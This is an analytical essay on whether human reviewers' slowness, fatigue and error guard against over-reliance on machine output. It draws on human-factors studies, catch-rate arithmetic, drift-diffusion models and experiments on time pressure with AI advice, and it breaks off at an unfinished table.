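# Whether human slowness, fatigue and error protect against over-reliance on machine output

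## The claim and how to measure protection

When a machine produces a diagnosis, a credit score or a piece of software, a person often has to decide whether to accept it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Governments and companies use human reviewers largely in the hope of stopping wrong output before it takes effect, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have spent decades examining how well the reviewers do.

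Some people argue that human reviewers protect against over-reliance on machines partly because they are slow, get tired and make mistakes, and so do not simply carry out whatever a machine recommends. In its strongest form, the argument is that a machine's error is dangerous because the machine can repeat it quickly, without pause and in exactly the same way every time. On this view, a perfectly quick, tireless and exact reviewer would pass the error on just as efficiently, while an ordinary person's slowness would delay it, fatigue would interrupt it and mistakes would keep it from being repeated exactly.

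That is really three arguments, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The premise about slowness is that a delay gives people time to question a recommendation. If a person takes two minutes to act on it, they can start to doubt it or check another source, or a colleague can object. But a reviewer who spends those two minutes waiting for a page to load or working through a backlog is just as slow, so the delay helps only if someone uses it to question the recommendation.

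The claim that fatigue protects against over-reliance assumes that tired people stop working, or that they know they are tired and take more care. The effect of stopping depends on the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing or makes the least effort. Suppose a bank's software proposes payments and a clerk must release each one. An exhausted clerk who goes home blocks every payment, whether fraudulent or legitimate. But if payments go out unless the clerk objects, they will all go out after the clerk leaves.

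The premise about error is that people misread, forget and judge the same case differently on different days (this last variation is called noise), so a large number of people will not all follow a machine into the same mistake. This protects people only if their mistakes differ from the machine's, which is not always the case. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to sort fictitious patients into cases of common cold, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an AI tool. One version of the tool had learned from data with too many dengue cases. People tend to neglect how common a disease is, and the two biases reinforced each other. The study was small and used lay participants, but it shows that the independence of human and machine error needs checking in each case.

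### Who argues for it and who against

Almost no scholars defend the whole claim. The best case for slowness comes from law. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that the designers of online services have removed too much friction, the resistance that slows people down and gives them a chance to stop, think and second-guess themselves. Their leading example is the online contract. One click creates a binding agreement, and people click by reflex because reading the terms would take longer than it is worth. Frischmann and Benesch would slow users down, for example by making them scroll through a page of terms or answer a question that tests whether they understand the most important ones.

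Of these two speed bumps, scrolling takes only a moment and little thought, while the question is hard to get past without thinking. This difference between delay and required deliberation is central to much of the evidence on friction.

Frischmann and Benesch treat friction as a means to other ends, and point out that nobody wants speed bumps on every street. They also warn that friction can backfire, because deliberation takes effort and people who face too much of it find it easier to give up and accept a default set by someone else. If that default is a machine's recommendation, friction can lead to over-reliance. In Speculative Friction's interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann extends the idea to medical AI, such as tools that help clinicians take notes during a visit. He argues that friction there might keep clinicians using their own expertise, but gives no measurements.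 *Losing Our Minds*, a commentary in the magazine The Humanist, describes hesitation as the moment in which a person takes responsibility for a decision. On that view, slowness would have value even if it never caught an error.

Engineers already build slowness into systems on purpose. *Desirable Inefficiency*, a 2018 law review article by Ohm and Frankle, collects examples. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. The iPhone of the time imposed no delay for the first four wrong passcodes, then one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. These delays barely inconvenience an owner with a poor memory, but they soon force a thief who is guessing codes to give up.

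The phone's delay works because it falls almost entirely on the person it is meant to stop, and because Apple's engineers could adjust it. Ohm and Frankle stress the need for adjustment, since too little inefficiency achieves nothing and too much makes a system unusable. Ordinary human slowness, by contrast, delays right recommendations along with wrong ones, and nobody chose the amount. Ohm and Frankle admit that even a designed delay wastes something. They cite an estimate that the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs take up 150,000 hours of human effort a day.

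They also take up the legal scholar Harry Surden's observation about safeguards that nobody designed. Walls and fences protected privacy for centuries without any law, until drones with cameras could fly over them. If human slowness protects against machine error, that safeguard is also accidental, and it will last until someone automates the approval step.

The closest support for the premise about error is Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, a 2024 essay on decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and sentencing. They argue that human and machine decisions differ in kind. Machines work on what someone has managed to quantify, and quantifying strips out detail that may have mattered. A risk score can estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but it can't settle how much that prospect should count in the sentence. They also defend human inconsistency, arguing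 that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias, because an algorithm applies its bias to every case, on a scale no person could match, whereas human decisions reach fewer people and vary more. For example, a prejudiced manager turns people away from one firm, while a prejudiced screening program bought by forty firms turns the same people away from all of them.

This seems right, but it is a point about how errors are spread. It gives no reason to think that inconsistent people make fewer errors or notice the machine's. Solove and Matsumi think people are bad at noticing them. They cite studies in which people defer readily to automated systems, overlook the systems' errors, and make results less accurate when they depart from the output. In one experiment, researchers gave participants the warnings about a reoffending-risk tool that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had required for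 judges, and the warnings had no significant effect on decisions. Disagreeing with a machine also takes courage, because the reviewer may have to justify it at length. Solove and Matsumi also quote three other legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who fear that a mixed system could combine the faults of humans and machines, with slow people holding up a fast algorithm and biased people undoing its consistency.

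None of these writers argues that fatigue protects anybody.

Woods makes the opposite case in *Robophobia*, a 2022 law review article. He uses the term for a bias against machines that make decisions, and he says people reject good advice because of it. Patients prefer a human diagnosis even after hearing that the computer's is better. Lawyers hesitate to search documents by computer, although this has proved more accurate than searching by hand. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical prediction had advantages over clinicians' intuitions. Large reviews of the evidence later supported him, but doctors went on preferring their intuitions. Woods wants people to ask whether an algorithm does better than the method now in use, rather than whether it has flaws. The remedies he discusses include banning humans from the loop.

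Woods concedes that people sometimes over-rely on machines, even ones they distrusted at first, and that badly designed algorithms do damage. Frischmann does not want friction everywhere. So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mostly about the quantitative question of whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common and which does more harm.

### What "purely logical" gets wrong

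People who make the claim often picture the machine as purely logical and human messiness as a healthy counterweight. That picture fits an older kind of program. In *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a 2020 opinion article, Bonnefon and Rahwan write that until recently people were used to machines that rigidly applied logical rules or formulas and gave predictable results. Popular psychology would call this slow thinking, which is explicit and step by step, with reasons that can be inspected. Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that someone wrote down, and their developers tend to compare them to fast thinking. Fast thinking takes in a great deal at once, leans towards whatever is usual or familiar, and reaches answers that the thinker cannot explain. Bonnefon and Rahwan insist that this is only an analogy and that machines do not think fast or slow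 in the human sense. Still, the comparison reverses the common picture. In high-stakes decisions, they write, the machine usually does the fast thinking and humans do the slow thinking.

Most current AI systems are trained on data. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a statistical model fitted to enormous amounts of text. It produces plausible text, which can be false. Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and in mathematics and programming a separate program can often check the result. This makes them look more like the logical machine that people often imagine. But the same statistical process produces both the steps and the answer, and a well-written chain of reasoning can contain a false step.

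A reviewer who is on guard against too much logic is watching for the wrong thing. Wrong output is often as fluent and assured as correct output, and the danger is that somebody believes it. To catch an invented court case in a legal brief, someone has to look the case up, and human moodiness doesn't help with that. The belief that machines are purely logical probably makes matters worse, since people who regard a machine's output as objective may, as Solove and Matsumi warn, trust it more than it deserves.

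### The terms, and what experiments count

Two other terms describe how people come to over-rely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other information, as when a doctor sees the software's diagnosis and stops looking at the patient's other results. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, as when an operator who should glance at a gauge every minute does so every hour. Neither term means the same as over-reliance, because a complacent operator whose machine is right all day has accepted no wrong output. Solove and Matsumi cite a finding that complacency seems to affect experts as much as novices, and that training does little against it.

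Experiments measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to establish whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Thirteen measured over-reliance, eight measured under-reliance, and sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy by itself can mislead, because a person who accepts everything from a machine that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without judging anything. The rate at which people agree with the machine is no better a measure, because agreement is good only when the machine is right.

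The imbalance between thirteen and eight matters because any intervention that makes people reject more advice, good or bad, will reduce over-reliance and appear successful in a study that measures only that. Raees and Papangelis report that several interventions had a positive influence, including steps that force people to think before they accept advice. But they also note that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and about a third used simulated AI.

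They list the eight possible combinations of the person's first answer, the machine's advice and the final decision, each of them right or wrong. In what they call the traditional view, two of the eight are over-reliance (the advice and the final decision were both wrong) and two are under-reliance (the advice was right but the final decision was wrong), regardless of the person's first answer.

A stricter scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and von Felten and colleagues use, counts only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch when the advice is right. A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both. These measures isolate discernment well because they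 exclude coincidental agreement with the machine. They also exclude cases where the person and the machine make the same mistake, which may be the worst cases for protection because nobody catches them.

### The test

To judge whether human review protects, we need two rates that together cover every case. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong machine outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects. Spotting a wrong diagnosis but replacing it with another wrong one does not count as a catch. The wrong-override rate, f, is the share of right machine outputs that the reviewer replaces with something wrong.

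Let a be the accuracy of the machine on its own. A share a of its outputs is right, and of these the fraction 1 − f survives review. A share 1 − a is wrong, and of these review puts right the fraction c. Adding the two gives

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Without review, the accuracy would have been a, so review changes it by (1 − a)c − af. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)c, the share of answers it corrects, is greater than af, the share it spoils.

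The table shows how a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 3% of correct ones would affect 1,000 outputs from machines of different quality.

| Machine accuracy | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% | +5.6 |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | +1.3 |
| 93% | 28 | 28 | 93.0% | 0 |
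| 98% | 8 | 29 | 95.9% | −2.1 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but has fewer errors to catch as the machine's accuracy, a, rises. Review stops helping once a passes c/(c + f), which is 93% for these rates.

The same arithmetic has long been familiar from screening for rare diseases. Von Felten and colleagues give the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Because about 1% of the women screened have the disease, only about 7% of those who test positive once actually have it, a figure that surprises even physicians. A human reviewer acts as a screening test for machine error. At the reviewer error rates given earlier, if the machine is right 90% of the time, about three in five of the overrides that turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right are improvements. If the machine is right 98% of the time,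 about one in five are, though the reviewer may feel just as sure.

The table holds c and f fixed as the machine improves, but both may well change. A better machine may leave only subtle errors, and its reviewers have less reason to stay alert, so the catch rate could fall while there are also fewer errors to catch. A rate measured with a mediocre system is therefore not a reliable estimate for a good one.

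If friction, such as a delay or an extra step, makes people more doubtful of all machine output and raises both c and f by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d(1 − a) − da, or d(1 − 2a). This is negative whenever a is above one half. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, raising both rates by five points reduces accuracy after review from 91.3% to 87.3%. To improve accuracy, friction has to raise c by more than a/(1 − a) times as much as it raises f. That multiple is nine at 90% machine accuracy and 49 at 98%, so friction has to be more selective when the machine is better.

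Random errors don't support the premise about error either. Suppose a machine is right with probability a, and a careless reviewer ignores it on a random share r of cases, relying instead on private judgement that is right with probability h. Compared with always following the machine, accuracy changes by r(h − a). If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, ignoring the machine in one case out of ten lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Ignoring it at random helps only if the person is more accurate than the machine, and then there is little reason to follow the machine at all.

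So far every mistake has counted the same, and in practice they rarely do. A tenfold overdose that gets past a pharmacist can kill, while a correct dose that the pharmacist wrongly lowers may only mean another prescription. Write L for the loss when a machine error gets through, M for the loss when a reviewer spoils a right output, and k for the cost of delay per case, including the reviewer's time. Review is then worth having if

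(1 − a)cL − afM > k.

This can justify keeping the reviewer in the bottom row of the table, even though that reviewer lowers accuracy. At 98% accuracy the left side is 0.008L − 0.0294M, which is positive once the loss from a machine error is more than about 3.7 times the loss from a spoiled right answer. At ten times the loss, review gains roughly 0.05M per case, not counting the delay. Solove and Matsumi's worry about consistent bias also applies here, because an error that repeatedly strikes the same people may deserve a larger L than one that falls at random. M can also be the larger loss, as when a reviewer overrules a machine's correct call to evacuate a building.

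Review delays every case, including those in which the machine was right and the reviewer agreed. With a catch rate of 40%, a reviewer delays 25 cases for each error corrected when the machine is 90% accurate, and 125 when it is 98% accurate. That may be worthwhile in the pharmacy, but it may make a system that has to respond within seconds unusable. A wait that changes neither c nor f only increases k.

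## What extra thinking time does to human judgement

The case for slowness depends on what people do with the extra time. Psychologists have found that extra time makes some judgements much more accurate and others no better at all, though they mostly studied people who had no machine to advise them. Most people still assume that more thought leads to better judgement. In a 2025 paper, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants rated deliberation above intuition even when they had only seconds to give the rating.

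### How evidence builds up to a decision

Psychologists usually explain the benefit of time by evidence accumulation. On this account, people take in evidence piece by piece, keep a running total and answer once the total is large enough. The best-known version is the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen and has to say whether most of them are moving left or right, and the correct answer is right. The running total, x, starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The person answers "right" if the total reaches +b and "left" if it reaches −b. In a very short time dt, the total changes by

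dx = v dt + s dW.

The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. It is higher when the evidence is clearer. The other term is noise, in which dW is a random step, equally likely to go up or down, and s sets the size of that step. The boundary, b, is the amount of evidence the person wants before answering. Response time also includes the time it takes to see the screen and press a key.

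Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary first. The probability of a correct answer is

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv/s²)),

which follows from the error rate in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016). The mean decision time takes one more step. Noise cancels out on average, so the average total at the moment of decision equals v times the mean time. That total is +b when the answer is right and −b when it is wrong, so its average is b times the difference between the accuracy and the error rate, which works out as b tanh(bv/s²). Dividing by v gives

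mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(bv/s²).

The same formula appears in a biology paper, *Hunchback promoters can readout morphogenetic positional information in less than a minute* (2019), which applies the model to genes.

The table gives the results when s is 1, both for evidence that points the right way (v = 1) and for evidence that has no bearing on the answer (v = 0).

| Boundary b | Accuracy, v = 1 | Mean time, v = 1 | Accuracy, v = 0 | Mean time, v = 0 |
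|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 2.99 | 50% | 9 |

With useful evidence, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by ten percentage points. Moving it from 2 to 3 takes nearly as much extra time but adds only about one and a half points. With useless evidence, the person is guessing no matter how long they take, and the decision is slow because only noise moves the total. Evidence can also mislead, as a good forgery does. The drift is then negative, and waiting for more evidence lowers accuracy. At v = −1, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 cuts accuracy from 11.9% to 1.8%.

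A person who raises the boundary gives up speed for accuracy. Researchers have found this speed-accuracy trade-off in monkeys, rodents and even insects, according to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*. An instruction to be fast or accurate can move the boundary, while making the task harder or easier can change the drift, as *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), on people's behaviour in traffic, describes a boundary that shrinks during the decision as one way to represent the urgency that time pressure may produce. The model is a simplification, and it does not fit every result if instructions change only the boundary, as the first paper's title indicates.

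Even when more time always improves the answer, the best stopping point is usually somewhere in the middle. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses a common measure, the reward rate, which divides the probability of a correct answer by the mean decision time plus the gap before the next decision. If v and s are both 1 and the gap is five units of time, a person gives about 14.0 correct answers per 100 units of time with the boundary at 0.5, 15.3 with it at 1, 14.2 at 2 and 12.5 at 3.

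### Why slow answers are often wrong

When people in experiments answer at their own pace, their wrong answers are commonly slower than their right ones, as *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* notes. The simple model predicts that both take equally long on average if every case is equally hard and the person starts without a leaning. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* sets out the usual explanation for the difference, which is that the drift varies from case to case.

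Suppose half the cases are easy (v = 2) and half are hard (v = 0.5), with b and s both equal to 1. The person gets 98% of the easy cases right, in an average of 0.48 units of time, and 73% of the hard ones, in 0.92. Nearly all the mistakes are on hard cases, so wrong answers take 0.90 units on average and right answers take 0.67. The extra time didn't cause the mistakes. If the same person raises the boundary b to 2, accuracy on the hard cases rises to 88%.

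A supervisor who sees that a clerk spent a long time on a file learns mainly that the file was hard. It would be a mistake to conclude that slow decisions are the safe ones, or that the clerk should hurry.

Some errors are fast because a person who already leans towards the wrong answer needs little evidence to choose it.

### Doctors who slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested the advice to slow down. They gave 20 written cases in internal medicine to residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they asked 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and in 2011 they asked 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent longer on each case (89 seconds, against 69 for the quick group) but got about the same share of diagnoses right (45.0% against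 44.5%, a difference well within chance).

The two groups of residents came from different years, without random assignment, so a difference in ability could have hidden a small benefit, though it is unlikely to have hidden a large one. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones.

That last result could simply mean that good diagnosticians are also quick. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, checked this by comparing each doctor's right answers with their wrong ones. They had 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States diagnose eight cases each. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones took 129. Residents also rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into them. The model predicts this pattern when some cases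 are harder than others.

It doesn't explain why the instruction to be careful failed to help, since a higher boundary should improve accuracy on hard cases too. A likely reason is that the drift was close to zero on many of these cases. A resident who has never learned which disease produces a set of symptoms will not work it out in another 20 seconds. Residents in the Canadian study who did better on their licensing examination also diagnosed more cases correctly, which supports this reading. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, supports it too. It describes a long dispute over whether biased fast thinking is the root cause of diagnostic error, and gives the central role to knowledge.

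A doctor who lacks knowledge could use extra time to look something up. Staal and colleagues asked the residents afterwards whether they had wanted to consult other resources, and in 63% of cases they had. But they wanted help almost as often when they were right (59%) as when they were wrong (68%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Each resident tended to be more confident in correct answers, but residents who were more confident overall were hardly more accurate than the rest. Some of the extra time for looking things up would therefore go to cases that didn't need it.

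Staal and colleagues had meant to test whether residents would repeat a recent diagnosis where it no longer fitted. Before the main task they showed residents similar-looking cases of another disease, but this mostly failed to induce the mistake. In the few cases where residents did repeat the earlier diagnosis, they took 115 seconds, the same as for correct answers, while other mistakes took 136 seconds. The comparison rests on 28 residents and was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, people misled by an earlier case don't slow down as they do when they are stuck, so their speed doesn't show that they need more time.

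### Answering twice

Popular accounts of fast and slow thinking suggest that the first answer to come to mind is often wrong and that slower thought corrects it. The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

To find out what slower thought adds, psychologists ask people to answer the same problem twice. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure. Participants see a pattern of four dots in a grid and must remember it while answering a reasoning problem within three seconds. The deadline and the memory task leave them little capacity to deliberate. Participants then see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer.

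Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used this method and found that people who ended up with the correct answer had often given it the first time. Those first answers were quick and confident, even though the problems suggested a tempting wrong answer. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports similar results from seven studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports the same pattern in simpler tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

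Cognitive ability seems to work in much the same way. *The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, found that people with greater cognitive capacity were more likely to correct a wrong first answer (a correlation of 0.22), but capacity was twice as strongly correlated with getting the first answer right (0.44).

In the experiments by Bago and De Neys, participants who felt less sure of their first answer spent longer on the second and were more likely to change it, the British Psychological Society reported. Reconsidering does some good, but the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compared several techniques and found that people made fewer errors on their second answer than on their first, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they made no fewer errors than a control group who answered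 once in the ordinary way, and in a modified version of the procedure they made more. The improvement between the two answers therefore came from lifting a severe deadline, and isn't evidence that people gain from thinking longer than they normally would.

The most encouraging result concerns false news. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested a disputed question: whether people thinking about politics use the time to find reasons for believing whatever suits their side or to work out what is true. In the main experiment, 1,012 online participants judged the accuracy of 16 real headlines from social media. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. One group answered first within seven seconds, while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then again with no time limit or memory task. Another group answered only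 once, in their own time.

With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Friction has to be selective in this way to improve accuracy. The result held whether or not a headline suited people's politics, and there was no sign that thinking made them more partisan. An earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave the same result.

The participants probably managed this because they already knew something relevant. An adult who follows the news knows roughly what politicians do and how real headlines sound, and can often tell after a moment's thought that a made-up story doesn't fit. But an invented dosage or a wrong figure in a set of accounts may not contradict anything the reader knows. The participants also believed few of the false headlines to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who are easily taken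 in.

Time to reconsider also helped less when people had already committed to a quick answer. For headlines that went against their politics, people who had answered under pressure and then reconsidered were worse at telling true from false than people who had answered only once, without pressure. Bago and colleagues call this anchoring.

### Choosing without deliberation

In 2004 and 2006 the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues published experiments suggesting that people make complicated choices better if they don't think about them. Participants typically read 48 statements about four cars, one after another. Some then think about the cars for three minutes while others do a word puzzle, and everyone picks a car. The correct choice is the car with the most good features. The theory was that the unconscious mind can handle much more information than conscious thought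 and keeps working during the puzzle. If so, a busy or distracted person would choose better than a careful one, which is close to the idea that human limits are an advantage.

In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of distracted participants chose correctly, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. But the six experiments had only 322 participants in total. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker repeated one of the studies with 98 Australian students, pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction improved choices. Supporters answered that the effect appears only under certain conditions, such as when the thinking period is short or the distraction is a word-search puzzle.

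Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore built those conditions into a much larger experiment, reported in *On making the right choice* (2015). Each of 399 students made one choice after deliberating and one after a word search. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the word search, a difference that was not significant. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These results were almost eight times more likely if distraction made no difference than if it helped as much as the supporters' experiments had suggested.

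The same paper combined 61 published comparisons. Sixteen were statistically significant. Twelve of these favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation, and the twelve were all among the less precise studies. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But journals may be more willing to publish a small study if its result is surprising. After a standard correction for this, the advantage fell to 0.018, with a margin of uncertainty from −0.10 to 0.14. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions either. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that new publications on the theory have slowly declined since 2011, while citations have kept rising.

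The students who thought about the cars did no better than those who searched for words, so the theory's failure isn't evidence that deliberation helps. Among those who thought about the cars, half could stop whenever they liked and took 23 seconds on average, while the rest had to wait the full three minutes. The first group chose correctly 56.9% of the time and the second 59.4%, which again was not a significant difference.

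Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that participants had already made up their minds while reading, and then at most looked for reasons to support their choice. Participants also had little new to consider, because the screen showed only the names and pictures of the options during the thinking period. Anybody who had forgotten a car's mileage could not check it.

### Waiting periods and impulse

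In all these experiments people were trying to get an answer right, but an enforced wait can also stop people from acting on a passing impulse. The best evidence for this comes from American laws that make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting a handgun. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) collected every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 and compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides.

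Something else about the states that chose to make buyers wait might explain the fall. The Brady Act, a federal law, provides a test that avoids this problem, because between 1994 and 1998 it imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not adopted one themselves. The estimated fall in this period was also 17%, after the researchers allowed for the background checks the law also required. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons. The evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in the main analysis, but the result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

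Luca and colleagues give three possible reasons why waiting periods for gun purchases work. The buyer's anger or despair may pass, the opportunity to use the gun may pass, or the wait may put off people who want a gun only for the moment. According to Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*, nobody knows how much each contributes. Some buyers may reconsider, but none of these requires them to reason better or learn anything new. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* proposes a similar mechanism for decisions in general, in which delay lets the first response fade by itself and gives others time to form.

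This is good evidence that a delay can protect people from impulse, and a short pause may be enough to stop someone from approving a document by reflex. But most wrong conclusions don't fade as anger does. Extra time helps correct them when the person has, or can get, information that bears on the error. A clerk who thinks a forged invoice is genuine on Monday will still think so on Friday, unless the clerk remembers that the supplier went out of business last year or rings the supplier to ask.

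## Waiting and time pressure after a machine has advised

Most people in those experiments had to find an answer themselves. A reviewer starts with the machine's answer, which changes what extra time can do. The source of the delay also matters. A slow program usually makes people wait before they have anything to review, but people have time to examine the answer if they decide slowly or the interface delays their decision.

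### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one comes across. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1974, proposed that people start from this anchor and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible, which is often still too near the anchor.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put anchoring on a machine's advice into a formula. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course, passing and failing are equally likely to begin with, and the machine predicts failure. Let E be the odds of passing that the student's record suggests, and R the odds that the machine is right. In simplified form,

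odds of passing = E / R^β.

A person who weights the machine's prediction correctly has β = 1, and an anchored person has a larger β. Suppose the record suggests odds of 3 to 1 in favor of passing, but a machine that is right two times out of three (R = 2) predicts failure. With β = 1, the odds of passing fall to 1.5 to 1, and the person should overrule the machine. With β = 2, they fall to 0.75 to 1, and the person accepts the machine's prediction.

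If people stop adjusting because they are short of time, more time should help. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users of language models may accept output unchecked when a task demands more time and thought than they can spare. But people may also spend the extra time justifying the machine's answer. Rastogi and colleagues also describe this possibility, which they call selective accessibility, where people use only the data that support one conclusion.

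The drift-diffusion model helps to separate two ways a machine's answer may anchor a person's judgement. The anchor may move the starting point towards the machine's answer, in which case fresh evidence gradually corrects it. Or it may bias the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds towards one answer, because the person mainly notices whatever agrees with the machine. In that case, if the machine is wrong, a longer look makes the person more confident in the wrong answer.

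### When the machine is slow

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. This supports slowness, but not quite the kind a reviewer has, because a reviewer already has the machine's answer. As Rastogi and colleagues describe the approach, people had to spend more time on their own decision before the prediction appeared, so there was no answer on the screen to anchor them. Judging an algorithm's overall accuracy is also different from spotting which of its answers is wrong.

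A machine's slowness can also affect how much people trust it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow algorithmic predictions less accurate and relied on them less. People seem to assume that prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't see slowness as a sign of extra effort.

This would reduce over-reliance, but a reviewer who trusts all slow output less will also reject more right answers, so accuracy may fall.

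*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that the length of the wait and the type of task changed how users judged the quality of a language model's responses, even though the same model produced all of them. The experiment measured users' impressions but did not test whether they rejected wrong answers. It does show that people read meaning into delays that have none. A delay would be a useful warning only if the program were slower on the questions it tends to get wrong, and a busy server can cause the same delay on an easy question.

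### Giving people longer to decide

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether having more time makes people anchor less on a machine's advice. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether secondary-school students would pass or fail, from ten facts such as absences and past failures. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers. The advice came from a simple statistical model, which the researchers described as 85% accurate. In the main test its predictions were right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions to create errors that participants knew enough to catch.

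Each participant judged 36 students, in randomly ordered blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Participants rejected 48% of the eight planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Because there were only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one meant giving the right one, so these percentages are catch rates.

On the other 28 predictions, participants disagreed with the machine about 10% of the time, however long they had. Twenty-one of these predictions were correct, so f would have been only about 13% even if every disagreement had been with a correct prediction. The extra time therefore seems to have improved discrimination, since participants rejected more of the planted errors without disagreeing noticeably more with the other predictions.

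The size of the gain is uncertain, since each extra second raised the rejection rate for planted errors by somewhere between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points. The planted errors were also easier to catch than the model's own. If participants rejected the model's own seven errors only 10% of the time, their rejection rate across all 15 errors rose from about 30% to about 40%.

It is also unclear whether being made to wait helped. Participants could not move on early, so the timer set both a minimum and a maximum. Someone who needed 20 seconds gained from having 25 instead of 10, but someone who had finished after 12 may have gained nothing from the other 13. The experiment is better evidence for relaxing a tight deadline than for delaying people who are ready to decide.

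Rastogi and colleagues then asked how to divide limited time among decisions. Their example is a company whose software flags so many suspicious invoices that its experts can't spend long on each. Suppose more time improves decisions when the machine's confidence is low but worsens them when it is high, because people become less likely to follow good advice. The best policy is then to give low-confidence cases the longest time available and high-confidence cases the shortest.

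The researchers tested this policy on 479 workers, using a model that was right 60% of the time and lacked three facts that the workers could see. Two groups had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One of these groups also saw a label giving the confidence as low or high. The table compares both groups with people who had no advice and with people whose time did not depend on the model's confidence.

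| Group | Seconds when the model was unsure | Right when the model was unsure and wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
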